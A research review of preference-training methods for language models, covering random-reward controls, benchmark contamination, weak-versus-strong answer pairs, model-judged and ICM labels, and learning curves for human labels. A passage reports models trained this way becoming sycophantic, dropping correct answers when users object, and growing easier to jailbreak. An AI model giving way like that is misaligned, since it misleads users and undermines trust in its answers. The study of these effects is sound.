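$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, clipping stops updates from pushing a rewarded token up further once its probability has risen by a fifth. A token that started at 2% reaches this limit at 2.4%. A token that started at 85% would reach it at 102%, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its rise. Over many updates, this difference could concentrate the policy on what it already tended to write, which would help only a model whose usual method works well.

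When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer helped on average. Results varied widely between runs when they deleted clipping from the code, and some runs still reached high accuracy. They also prevented clipping by changing the batch sizes. Those runs were steadier but made only an eighth as many updates, so the lack of improvement may partly reflect less training.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with similar settings and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the team calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. The calculation isn't decisive, because the unclipped part averages to zero under random rewards, so even a small correction could matter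 if it pushed steadily in one direction. The training runs are better evidence, and they show that random rewards can help without clipping. The two teams used different prompts and software, which may explain the disagreement.

Clipping made the policy's answers less varied in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and removing it made them more varied. Accuracy improved in some runs with clipping and some without, so less varied answers can't fully explain the improvement.

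### Had the model seen the test?

Qwen's pretraining data may have included the MATH-500 problems and their answers. If so, random rewards might only make the model recall those answers more often. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examines this possibility using random rewards, rewards for any wrong answer, and rewards for a common wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, summarises the main evidence. Given 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark whose problems were not in the pretraining data, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

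Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. They tracked perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to give wrong answers. On MATH-500, perplexity fell for the correct answers but rose for the full text of the problems and answers. In Llama and OLMo, it rose for both.

They then copied internal activations from the trained model into the original, layer by layer, to see which layers restored the newly correct answers. Copying worked well up to layer 20 but much less well from layer 21 onward. They conclude that layers 18–20 trigger the recall of stored answers. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons in this region raised or lowered performance on the contaminated benchmarks.

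This is good evidence that recall contributes to the MATH-500 gain, but it may overstate how much. Yan and colleagues treated every question that changed from wrong to right as leaked, so they may have counted some that the model solved with better methods. Scores on their clean comparison, LiveMathBench, also improved slightly, and the same questions improved with correct, incorrect and random rewards. They attribute these gains to better formatting and existing abilities. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which recalling an answer can't explain. But it stopped using code when they reworded the problems, so the method may depend on familiar wording.

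### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues propose that a model benefits from random rewards when most of its answers are already correct, because few wrong answers are then available to be rewarded by accident. If $n$ of $G$ answers are correct, random rewards take away an average of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

units of the advantage that correct rewards would have given the correct answers (before dividing by the standard deviation). With 16 answers, the loss is 4 units when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are.

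The formula explains why training is smoother for strong models, but not why they improve. The loss equals the total advantage that correct rewards would have provided, so correct answers gain nothing on average, however strong the model is. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model with two correct answers out of 16 loses the same 1.75 units as one with 14.

The experiments partly support the idea. A Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 started at 65.6% on MATH-500 and reached 76.6% within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping, before training became unstable. It also improved with clipping. The smaller and weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains. When the training questions came from past AIME contests, which are harder, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving much, while two stronger models improved at first.

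Chen and colleagues conclude that the effect isn't limited to contaminated Qwen models. But they say the Llama model's base and teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so recall could explain its improvement there.

### The same answers with different learners

A model's strength affects both the answers it produces during training and how it changes in response to them. Mao and colleagues separated these two effects using two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one trained on five billion more tokens of selected, higher-quality data, a stage called mid-training. Each version wrote a set of answers to arithmetic problems, the researchers assigned the answers random rewards, and both versions then trained on the same answers and rewards.

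| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Each row summarises 16 runs. The later version gained more from either set of answers, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance can't be the full explanation. The researchers generated the arithmetic problems themselves, so neither version is likely to have memorised them.

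Picking out the best runs, such as the one that reached 80%, requires the correct answers, so the selection adds information about correctness that the random rewards lacked. The average gain was much smaller than the gain in the best runs, and it is a fairer measure of what random rewards do.

Mao and colleagues also trained OLMo-2 from many points in its development, this time on fresh answers. Very early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points and random ones 4.3. Early in mid-training, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points, mostly because four of eight runs did very well. But across twelve mid-training versions, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded ten points in only three.

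Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still began with an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction apparently prompted mathematical behaviour that random updates could sometimes strengthen.

### When random rewards do damage

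All of these experiments used prompts that were about mathematics or at least looked mathematical. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) compared training on 100 maths prompts with training on 10,000 varied ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the varied prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. Random rewards on the maths prompts reproduced the gain seen in the earlier experiments, but on the varied prompts they barely improved accuracy on one maths benchmark and reduced it on another.

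OLMo 3 got worse in both conditions. With varied prompts, its answers became more random after about 400 steps, and its scores for maths, general knowledge and following instructions collapsed. With only maths prompts, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 86% to about 32%, but its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points.

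The GSM8K result is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong models benefit from random rewards, since OLMo 3 began with 86% accuracy. Clay and colleagues suggest that narrow training strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, and that Qwen happens to tend towards good methods. The comparison changed both the number of prompts and their variety, so it doesn't show whether repetition or the narrow subject matters more.

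Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism an open question, and no single explanation fits all the results. Recall probably accounts for part of the gain on MATH-500, but not for the gains on newly generated arithmetic. Different teams have found different effects from clipping. The best-supported conclusion is that random rewards can change how often a model uses abilities it already has, which can improve or worsen its performance.

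### Using the control in preference training

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points from correct rewards, only 7.7 more than from random ones. Without the random control, a researcher might attribute the entire gain to the answer key. For the OLMo models in the same study, almost all of the gain would disappear without the answer key. How much a reward seems to add depends heavily on the starting model, and the same could be true of preference labels.

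The difference between the two gains is only a rough measure, because correct rewards can change a model in other ways. During training with the answer key, Qwen's use of code rose, then fell as its plain-language answers improved. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward controls and tests on several model families. This advice matters because Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in their survey used a Qwen model. They also recommend benchmarks newer than the model and several runs of each experiment.

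In RLHF, a researcher can build a random control by tossing a coin to set the reward for each new answer, as in these experiments, or by training a reward model on shuffled preference labels. The shuffled labels contain no information about quality, but the resulting reward model still gives the same answer the same score every time, so if it happens to score long answers higher, the policy can learn to write them. A researcher can use the coin toss to test what the training procedure does without any consistent reward, and shuffled labels to test what the whole process does without human judgment. DPO has no separate reward to randomise, so only shuffled labels apply. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, training DPO on shuffled labels left the policy slightly worse than the SFT model.

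The 74% figure from the maths experiments is not an estimate of how much RLHF would achieve without informative labels. Those experiments reward a single correct answer, whereas a reward model gives graded scores to open-ended ones. Shao and colleagues also trained without the KL penalty that is usual in RLHF, and DPO doesn't use clipping.

A maths benchmark counts correct answers, but a win rate could rise just because random rewards happened to strengthen a habit of writing long answers or lists. Researchers would so need to check the length and formatting of the random-reward control's answers as well as its win rate.

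## Replacing human labels with rules and model judgments

Random labels show what training does without any information about quality. The substitutes developers use in practice carry such information in varying amounts. Length and readability rules use only an answer's visible form. Other rules use how the pair was made, such as which model wrote each answer. A model acting as a judge reads both answers. One recent method has a pretrained model label a whole dataset so that the labels are consistent with one another.

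### A larger model's answer over a smaller one's

The size rule from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* marks the larger model's answer as chosen, without a judge. The paper tests the rule on the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each of about 265,000 prompts, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct writes the chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct writes the rejected one. The standard Tülu 3 data takes answers from much stronger models and has GPT-4o score them, which costs about $10,000.

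The table gives the average score on 11 benchmarks after DPO.

| Preference data | What decides the label | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | Model size | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | Model size | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | Model size | 63.4 |
| The same 3B and 1.5B answers | GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Standard Tülu 3 data | GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The 3B model, which wrote the chosen answers, scores only 57.5, almost six points below the trained model. GPT-4o's labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of these pairs, and replacing the rule with those labels brought no improvement. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels also wrote answers about 200 characters longer, probably because GPT-4o tends to choose longer answers.

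This comparison is good evidence that a free model prior can replace an expensive one. Because it includes no human labels, it is only indirect evidence that a free prior can replace annotators.

### Why a weak pair can teach a stronger model

Imitating a weaker model's answers usually makes a model worse. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to imitate the chosen answers, all written by weaker models, in a filtered version of UltraFeedback lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it with DPO on the same pairs instead raised the average to 64.5.

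A simpler experiment with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct shows why. The model normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, but training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised it to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, the average barely changed. The model learned from the original pairs to write more headings, but not when to stop.

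The researchers also prove a version of this for logistic regression, in which a model is a list of weights $\theta$ that sorts points into two classes. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights that make no mistakes. A stronger teacher $\theta_c$ supplies the chosen labels and a weaker teacher $\theta_r$ the rejected ones. On average, training moves the student in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

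A teacher with 70% accuracy has a cosine similarity of 0.59 with $\theta^*$, and one with 60% accuracy has 0.31. Subtracting the weaker teacher from the stronger leaves 0.28 in the direction of $\theta^*$. The rest of the difference is the teachers' errors. If these point in random directions and there are many weights, they rarely reinforce the student's own errors. With more than 2,000 weights, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve a student that is already 80% accurate. Training must also stop before the student picks up the teachers' errors.

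Real models from one family share training data and tendencies, so the assumption of random errors is doubtful. The experiments support the theory only partly. Across the 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. In those runs, DPO lowered the probability of both answers, which were both much better than what the student could write.

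### Delta learning in a released model

Developers use this method. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes open models whose preference data pairs answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B. The 7B reasoning model's average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5 with further training to imitate the 32B answers, but rose from 70.3 to 72.9 with DPO on the pairs. After later reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model still scored higher with the DPO stage (74.1) than without it (71.9), based on one run of each.

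The developers chose the size rule for this model partly because few open reasoning models were available to provide varied answers. For the chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, they combined size-labelled pairs with pairs judged by a GPT model and found that the two kinds of pairs complemented each other.

The chat version also became more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged, which nobody intended. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models factual questions that the models could answer correctly, then objected with lines such as "That's wrong!" Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

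Most of the rise in sycophancy came from the size-labelled half of the data. Training on that half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing its labels lowered the rate to 0.6%. The judged half alone produced less than half of the full increase. Qwen3 32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and DPO trains the policy towards whatever distinguishes the two writers. Across 15 pairs of writers, the log ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

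Blank and colleagues found no examples of this behaviour in the training pairs, only 4% of which were conversations with more than one turn. Filtering out suspicious pairs didn't help much. An annotator checking the pairs one at a time would therefore probably have approved the labels. The problem arose because the preferred response always came from the same model.

Safety can suffer in the same way. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, training the student to prefer the 3B model's answers over the 1.5B model's lowered its average jailbreak resistance from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 for the standard Tülu 3 data.

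### When style reveals the writer

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, dispute the claim that one pair of writers works as well as judged data. Suppose the larger model shows some stylistic feature in a fraction $p_c$ of its answers, and the smaller model in a fraction $p_r$. If the models write independently, the feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

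$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses headings in 80% of answers and the smaller one in 30%, a rule that checks only for headings is right 75% of the time. Adding more data from the same two models doesn't make this rule less accurate. When many writers contribute both the winning and losing answers, the same feature may appear in the winner of one pair and the loser of another.

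The researchers took an existing preference dataset, with answers from many models and labels from a model judge, and made new versions in which a single pair of models answered the same prompts. Training on the original data raised the average score of OLMo 2 1B on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did better with the original data. During training, the models ranked the single-pair answers correctly much more often than the original ones, yet training on the single-pair answers hardly improved their benchmark scores. This suggests that they were learning to recognise which model wrote each answer.

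On school maths problems, a simple classifier that saw only formatting separated one model pair's chosen and rejected answers perfectly (AUC 1.0). For another pair, the AUC was 0.83. When Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models ranked by benchmark scores, three of four student models improved more than with a single pair, but they still gained far less than with the judged data.

This result conflicts with the earlier finding that the size rule matched judged data for Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Length may explain some of the difference. The 3B model's chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the 1.5B model's rejected ones, whereas Qwen3 4B's answers were longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs. But pairs of OLMo 2 models with little difference in length also worked poorly. The two studies used different prompts, students and writers, so the cause is still unclear.

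The size rule is also less reliable for single answers than for averages. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) separates the gap in ability between two models from the gap in quality within a particular pair of answers, which can vary enormously. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked size-based labels against known answers. Among pairs that the answer key could separate, the labels were right 84.5–89.1% of the time on agent tasks but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks. The key could separate fewer than a quarter of all pairs, mostly because both answers were wrong in the rest. With one family of search models, training a stronger student to prefer the 7B answers over the 3B answers made it slightly worse.

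### A model as the judge

A judge that reads both answers can correct the size rule when the smaller model gives the better answer. Anthropic popularised this approach in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a model picked the less harmful answer according to written principles. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

In an early direct comparison at Google, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) trained one set of policies on labels from people and another on labels from a language model. For summaries, human raters preferred the human-label policy to the SFT model 73% of the time and the model-label policy to the SFT model 71% of the time. When raters compared the two policies directly, they chose each equally often. On a test of harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of the model-label policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% of the human-label policy's.

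The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes turning a judge model's probabilities into graded labels, so that a near tie affects the reward model less than a clear win.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 70B to pick the more helpful and harmless of two answers to user requests from the Alpaca dataset. The model matched the majority vote of four people on 65.5% of test pairs when trained on 2,048 labels from individual crowdworkers, and on 65.2% when trained on GPT-4o's labels for the same pairs.

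That is a strong case for the cheaper source when a developer needs a few thousand ordinary labels. But people and GPT-4o may be right about different pairs even though they are equally accurate, in which case using both would work better than using either alone. Replacing the disputed human labels in HelpSteer2 with the choices of six reward models produced a worse policy than keeping them.

### Sending only some pairs to people

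If a model labels most of the data and people label the rest, the improvement over model labels alone measures what the human labels add. *RLTHF* (2025) starts with labels from GPT-4o, trains a reward model, and then adds human labels for selected pairs over several rounds.

| Dataset | Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels | Pairs labelled by people | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 74.7% | 6% | 89.6% |
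| TL;DR (Reddit summaries) | 78.8% | 7% | 88.0% |

The accuracies on HH-RLHF correspond to at least 0.18 bits per label before the human labels were added and at least 0.52 bits after, by the bound $1-H(a)$. Correcting 6% of labels can directly raise their accuracy by at most six percentage points, so a gain of almost 15 points suggests that the reward model generalized from the corrections to many other pairs. That would require GPT-4o's mistakes to follow patterns.

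89.6% is surprisingly high, given that the best text-only model in an experiment described earlier reached 72% on HH-RLHF and the noise ceiling implied by InstructGPT's labellers is at most 84%. The test labels may have been more consistent than ordinary crowdworkers' choices. If so, the experiment shows that a few corrections can teach a consistent standard, which is easier than predicting what a random annotator will choose.

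*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses a similar division of labour to build a large public reward model. Annotators verify a small part of the data, the "gold" set, under a strict protocol. Language models, guided by those preferences, label a larger "silver" set. The developers then look for pairs similar to those that the current reward model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence. Finally, one reward model from this process and another trained only on the human-verified data select more pairs without human help.

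The best pairs to send to people depend on the goal. HyPER, a 2025 method by Miranda and colleagues, predicts how well a reward model would perform when trained on different mixtures of human and model labels, then chooses a mixture. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), HyPER was tested on reward models and best-of-n sampling, but not on DPO or reinforcement learning. The 2026 paper's own method uses a limited budget for human labels on the comparisons that would most improve the result for users with different preferences. Even if the model judge agrees with the average person on a pair, a human label could still be worth collecting if some groups would choose differently.

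### Labels that fit together

A model can also label data without being trained as a judge or given any human examples. Pretrained models do badly when simply asked which answer is better, with an accuracy of about 50% on Alpaca. To get better labels from the same models, Wen and colleagues developed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another.

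For a dataset $D$ of examples $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D)$$

The sum measures how confidently the pretrained model can infer each label from the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labels that rank answer A above B and also B above A. $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

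The researchers illustrate this with four statements. One says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another says the reverse. The other two make the same opposing claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Labeling honesty and cheating as the harmless choices is not contradictory, but a model given the honesty label will assign the cheating label a low probability. If honesty and correct code are labeled harmless, each label makes the other more probable to the model. Reversing every label would also be consistent, but it conflicts with the model's existing concept of "harmless".

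Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one gradually:

1. Give about eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example and let the pretrained model choose its most likely label, given the current labels.
3. Resolve any contradictions by trying the consistent alternatives and keeping the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount $d$, keep it anyway with probability $e^{-d/T}$.

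The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. A change that lowers the score by 10 points has a 37% chance of being accepted at the first step and about 0.02% after 2,000 steps. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from a poor start. ICM can also return to an example and change its label, and it usually needs two to four steps per example.

After ICM labels the data, the researchers fine-tune the pretrained model on it. The table compares the accuracy of models trained on different labels.

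| Source of the training labels | Checking maths solutions | Spotting false claims | Choosing the better Alpaca answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
| Individual crowdworkers | – | – | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |

Only the last column concerns preferences. ICM leads the crowdworkers there by 2.5 points, but with 933 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Each crowdworker label was one person's choice, while the test labels were majority votes of four people. Averaging human labels, or using more of them, might have closed the gap.

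ICM's mistakes also do less harm than random ones. When the researchers randomly flipped enough correct labels to match ICM's accuracy, models given the resulting labels as examples did worse than models given ICM's. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the models just tolerate noise. The researchers suggest that ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task.

Human labels can be unreliable when people are bad at the task. Five annotators tried to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, and they were right 60% of the time on the test pairs. A model trained with ICM and a model trained on the true answers were each right about 80% of the time.

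### An assistant trained without new human labels

Wen and colleagues then used a faster version of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model judged which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and the researchers trained a reward model on these labels. For comparison, they trained another on the same pairs with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. Each reward model guided 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

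A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants on prompts from RewardBench. They were level on average, but the assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. It also needed less than half the training to reach the same score on chat prompts.

This is the best available evidence that a model prior can replace human labels in a realistic setting, but the comparison is with 5,000 human labels. Commercial projects can use far more. Meta's Llama 2 chat models, for example, used about three million human preferences. The scores also came from a reward model rather than people, and that model had probably learned from human labels itself.

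In tests of the reward models, also on RewardBench, the result depended on the number of human labels and the model. With Claude 4 Sonnet, training on ICM labels for 5,000 pairs beat training on 512 human labels by 6%, but training on all 5,000 human labels did better than ICM on average. The difference was clearest on two difficult sets, one of subtle chat comparisons and one of mathematics, where most of the reward models were close to guessing and the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, ICM stayed slightly ahead even of training on 5,000 human labels.

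So the stronger model made better use of the human labels on the hardest comparisons. One experiment can't establish a trend, but it goes against the idea that human labels must lose value as pretrained models improve.

### Moral judgments

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to morality, where many people would expect to need human labels. It tested four open models on 2,024 everyday moral judgments from Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice.

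ICM's labels matched the human judgments at least 81% of the time with every model. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human ones. On ETHICS, a benchmark organised by moral theory, human labels did slightly better than ICM's raw labels, and fine-tuning on ICM's labels closed most of the gap.

ICM raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 65% to 86% on common-sense cases, but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which of two situations is more pleasant. One of those questions compares an afternoon of hide-and-seek that made a little brother laugh with one that tired him out enough to nap without whining. A model may have read many statements that lying is wrong without having learned how people weigh such small differences.

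Alizadeh and colleagues also trained reward models and policies on Norm Bank. The reward model based on ICM reached 71–75% accuracy, close to that of the one trained on human labels, and the resulting policy won 71.7% of comparisons with the policy trained on human labels. That margin is puzzling because the ICM reward model was no more accurate. They don't say in the main text who or what judged the comparisons, so the accuracies are more useful than the win rate.

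High accuracy here means agreement with the people who labelled the benchmarks. For ETHICS, these were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset excludes cases on which they disagreed. ICM therefore recovered judgments that were widely shared within that group. Nobody tested it on the disputed cases, where a model can't simply repeat a common opinion.

### The human judgment inside a model prior

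Model priors already contain some human judgment. When GPT-4o's labels match crowdworkers' labels, new human labels may be redundant because GPT-4o has already learned from similar ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used in post-training may limit how well models like GPT-4o judge answers, which would explain why GPT-4o did no better than the crowdworkers on Alpaca.

ICM is a better test because it starts from models that have only been pretrained. Those models still learned from human writing, including reviews, arguments, advice columns and forum posts in which people say which answers they like. ETHICS takes some of its cases from a Reddit forum where users judge each other's behaviour, and a pretrained model was probably trained on many similar discussions. Recent pretraining data may also include text written by chat models, which would carry over some effects of earlier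 preference labels.

People also wrote the question that ICM answers, selected the pairs and decided what counted as a contradiction for the experiments. Without the contradiction rule, ICM almost always gave every Alpaca example the same label. Wen and colleagues expect people to keep writing the principles for such systems and checking that models interpret them as intended.

None of this weakens the results for a developer deciding whether to buy another 5,000 labels. If a pretrained model can already supply the same judgments, the new labels add little, wherever the model learned to make those judgments. But the results don't show that developers could have done without human judgment from the beginning, because replacing the new labels leaves all the earlier human judgment in place.

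By the same argument, model priors are likely to fail on preferences that the model has little basis for predicting. Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that preference. A few human labels would have revealed it. Real preferences can be just as hard to guess. Reddit users and HH-RLHF annotators disagree about flippant jokes, and a company may want its assistant to follow a policy that no pretraining text describes.

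*Foundations of Large Language Models* recommends AI feedback for well-defined tasks with objective measures and human feedback for values and subtle preferences. The results of the Claude experiment were nearly the opposite, with human labels doing better on mathematics and coding and worse on chat and safety. It may be better to choose based on whether the annotators have knowledge that the model lacks. Skilled annotators can check a difficult proof or program more reliably than some models, but a model can easily predict a crowdworker's view of an ordinary chat answer.

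Human labels also remain the standard for evaluating other sources of labels. The Alpaca comparison could rank ICM above the crowdworkers only because four other people had judged each test pair.

### Human preference data in 2026

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the leading developers' latest models is not publicly known. Many new projects use AI feedback or existing reward models instead of collecting human labels.

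Public collections of human choices include Anthropic's HH data, PRISM, Community Alignment and votes from Chatbot Arena. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference as the largest recent human datasets released for training models. But as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Public datasets also can't fully replace a developer's own. Preference training works best on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each model has its own tendencies and mistakes. Public labels compare answers from other models, often old ones. To measure what human labels add to a current model, a researcher would therefore have to buy new labels for that model's answers, which few academic groups can afford at full scale.

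## How many labels training needs

A developer with 20,000 labels can estimate what another thousand would add from a learning curve, which plots a model's performance against the number of labels it trained on. Where the curve is flat, more labels of the same kind add little, possibly because a cheap prior could have predicted them. But curves also flatten for other reasons, including a poor choice of pairs to label.

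### The next thousand labels

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* includes one of the first curves of reward model accuracy against the number of labels. OpenAI researchers trained reward models of seven sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons, and each doubling of the labels raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points.

If accuracy rises by $c$ points each time the number of labels doubles, one more label after the first $n$ adds about $c/(n\ln 2)$ points, so each additional label adds less than the one before.

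| Labels already collected | Gain from the next 1,000, in points |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.19 |
| 16,000 | 0.10 |
| 32,000 | 0.05 |
| 64,000 | 0.02 |

The 56,000 labels between 8,000 and 64,000 added about 3.3 points. At the same rate, the next 3.3 points would take 448,000 more.

This curve climbs steeply and then looks almost flat on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling of the labels has the same width, it is a straight line. The ordinary axis is better for judging how much the next batch of labels will help, and the logarithmic axis is better for comparing methods. If one method's line is parallel to another's and to its left, the first method always needs the same fraction of the second's labels to perform equally well. If the lines spread apart, its advantage grows with the amount of data.

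Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a larger gain than doubling the labels gave. A better pretrained model can evidently provide some of what extra labels add. But the labels still added information that simple measures lacked. On summaries written by policies already trained with human feedback, a summary's log-probability under the supervised model, a rough measure of fluency, matched people's choices no more than half the time. The reward models matched them 62% of the time.

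### What the later labels teach

A much longer learning curve shows when a reward model learns to use answer length. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, using votes as labels. They tracked accuracy separately for pairs where the longer answer won and pairs where the shorter one did.

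Very early in training, accuracy was already 82% on pairs where the longer answer had won, and it stayed near that level. On pairs where the shorter answer had won, accuracy started at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. A rule that always picks the longer answer would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so even the early model was using more than length. Since most of the later improvement came on pairs this rule gets wrong, the first labels may be the easiest to replace with a surface prior. Later labels may be harder to replace, even though each adds less accuracy.

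As training data increased, the loss kept falling on tests with deliberately flawed answers, but not on three tests of general preference: Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2's annotations and GPT-4's judgments. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model was giving less weight to style while some of the judges still rewarded it. Adjusting for style improved the largest model's measured performance, but it didn't explain why extra training data failed to help.

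The 72-billion-parameter model was also used to pick the best of 256 answers. AlpacaEval's judge rated the picks highest after 0.6 million training pairs. With Arena-Hard's judge, whose instructions call for concise answers, the ratings kept rising until 10 million pairs.

The source of the labels can matter as much as their number. In the same work, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons predicted 63.3% of Chatbot Arena votes after adjustment for style. Training the same model on about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, which GPT-4 labelled, gave 63.2%.

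### When more data stops helping

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) cites *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that current RLHF methods gain little even from much more preference data. The earlier paper's results are more mixed than that.

The plateau that Hou and colleagues found came from adding prompts without adding human judgments. They trained a policy with PPO on more than 200,000 prompts, using a fixed reward model. The reward rose throughout, but scores in mathematics and programming improved quickly and then levelled off. The plateau therefore shows the limits of training longer against the same reward. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a similar problem. Using 20% or 50% of a newly collected set of training prompts, instead of 10%, made the policy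 worse, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts.

Hou and colleagues trained a reward model on 11,000 maths questions with up to 40 solutions each, labelled as correct or incorrect, and tested how well it picked the best of several new solutions. Its performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions. For the same total number of solutions, it did better with more questions and fewer solutions per question. These labels record correctness rather than preference, but the results show that the value of a label can depend on what else the dataset contains.

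Preference data can still be highly redundant. Shen and colleagues needed only 10–25% of HH-RLHF to reach 95% of the full dataset's accuracy. In simulated experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the best reward their policies could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase added slightly less than the one before. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. A straight line explained only 57%.

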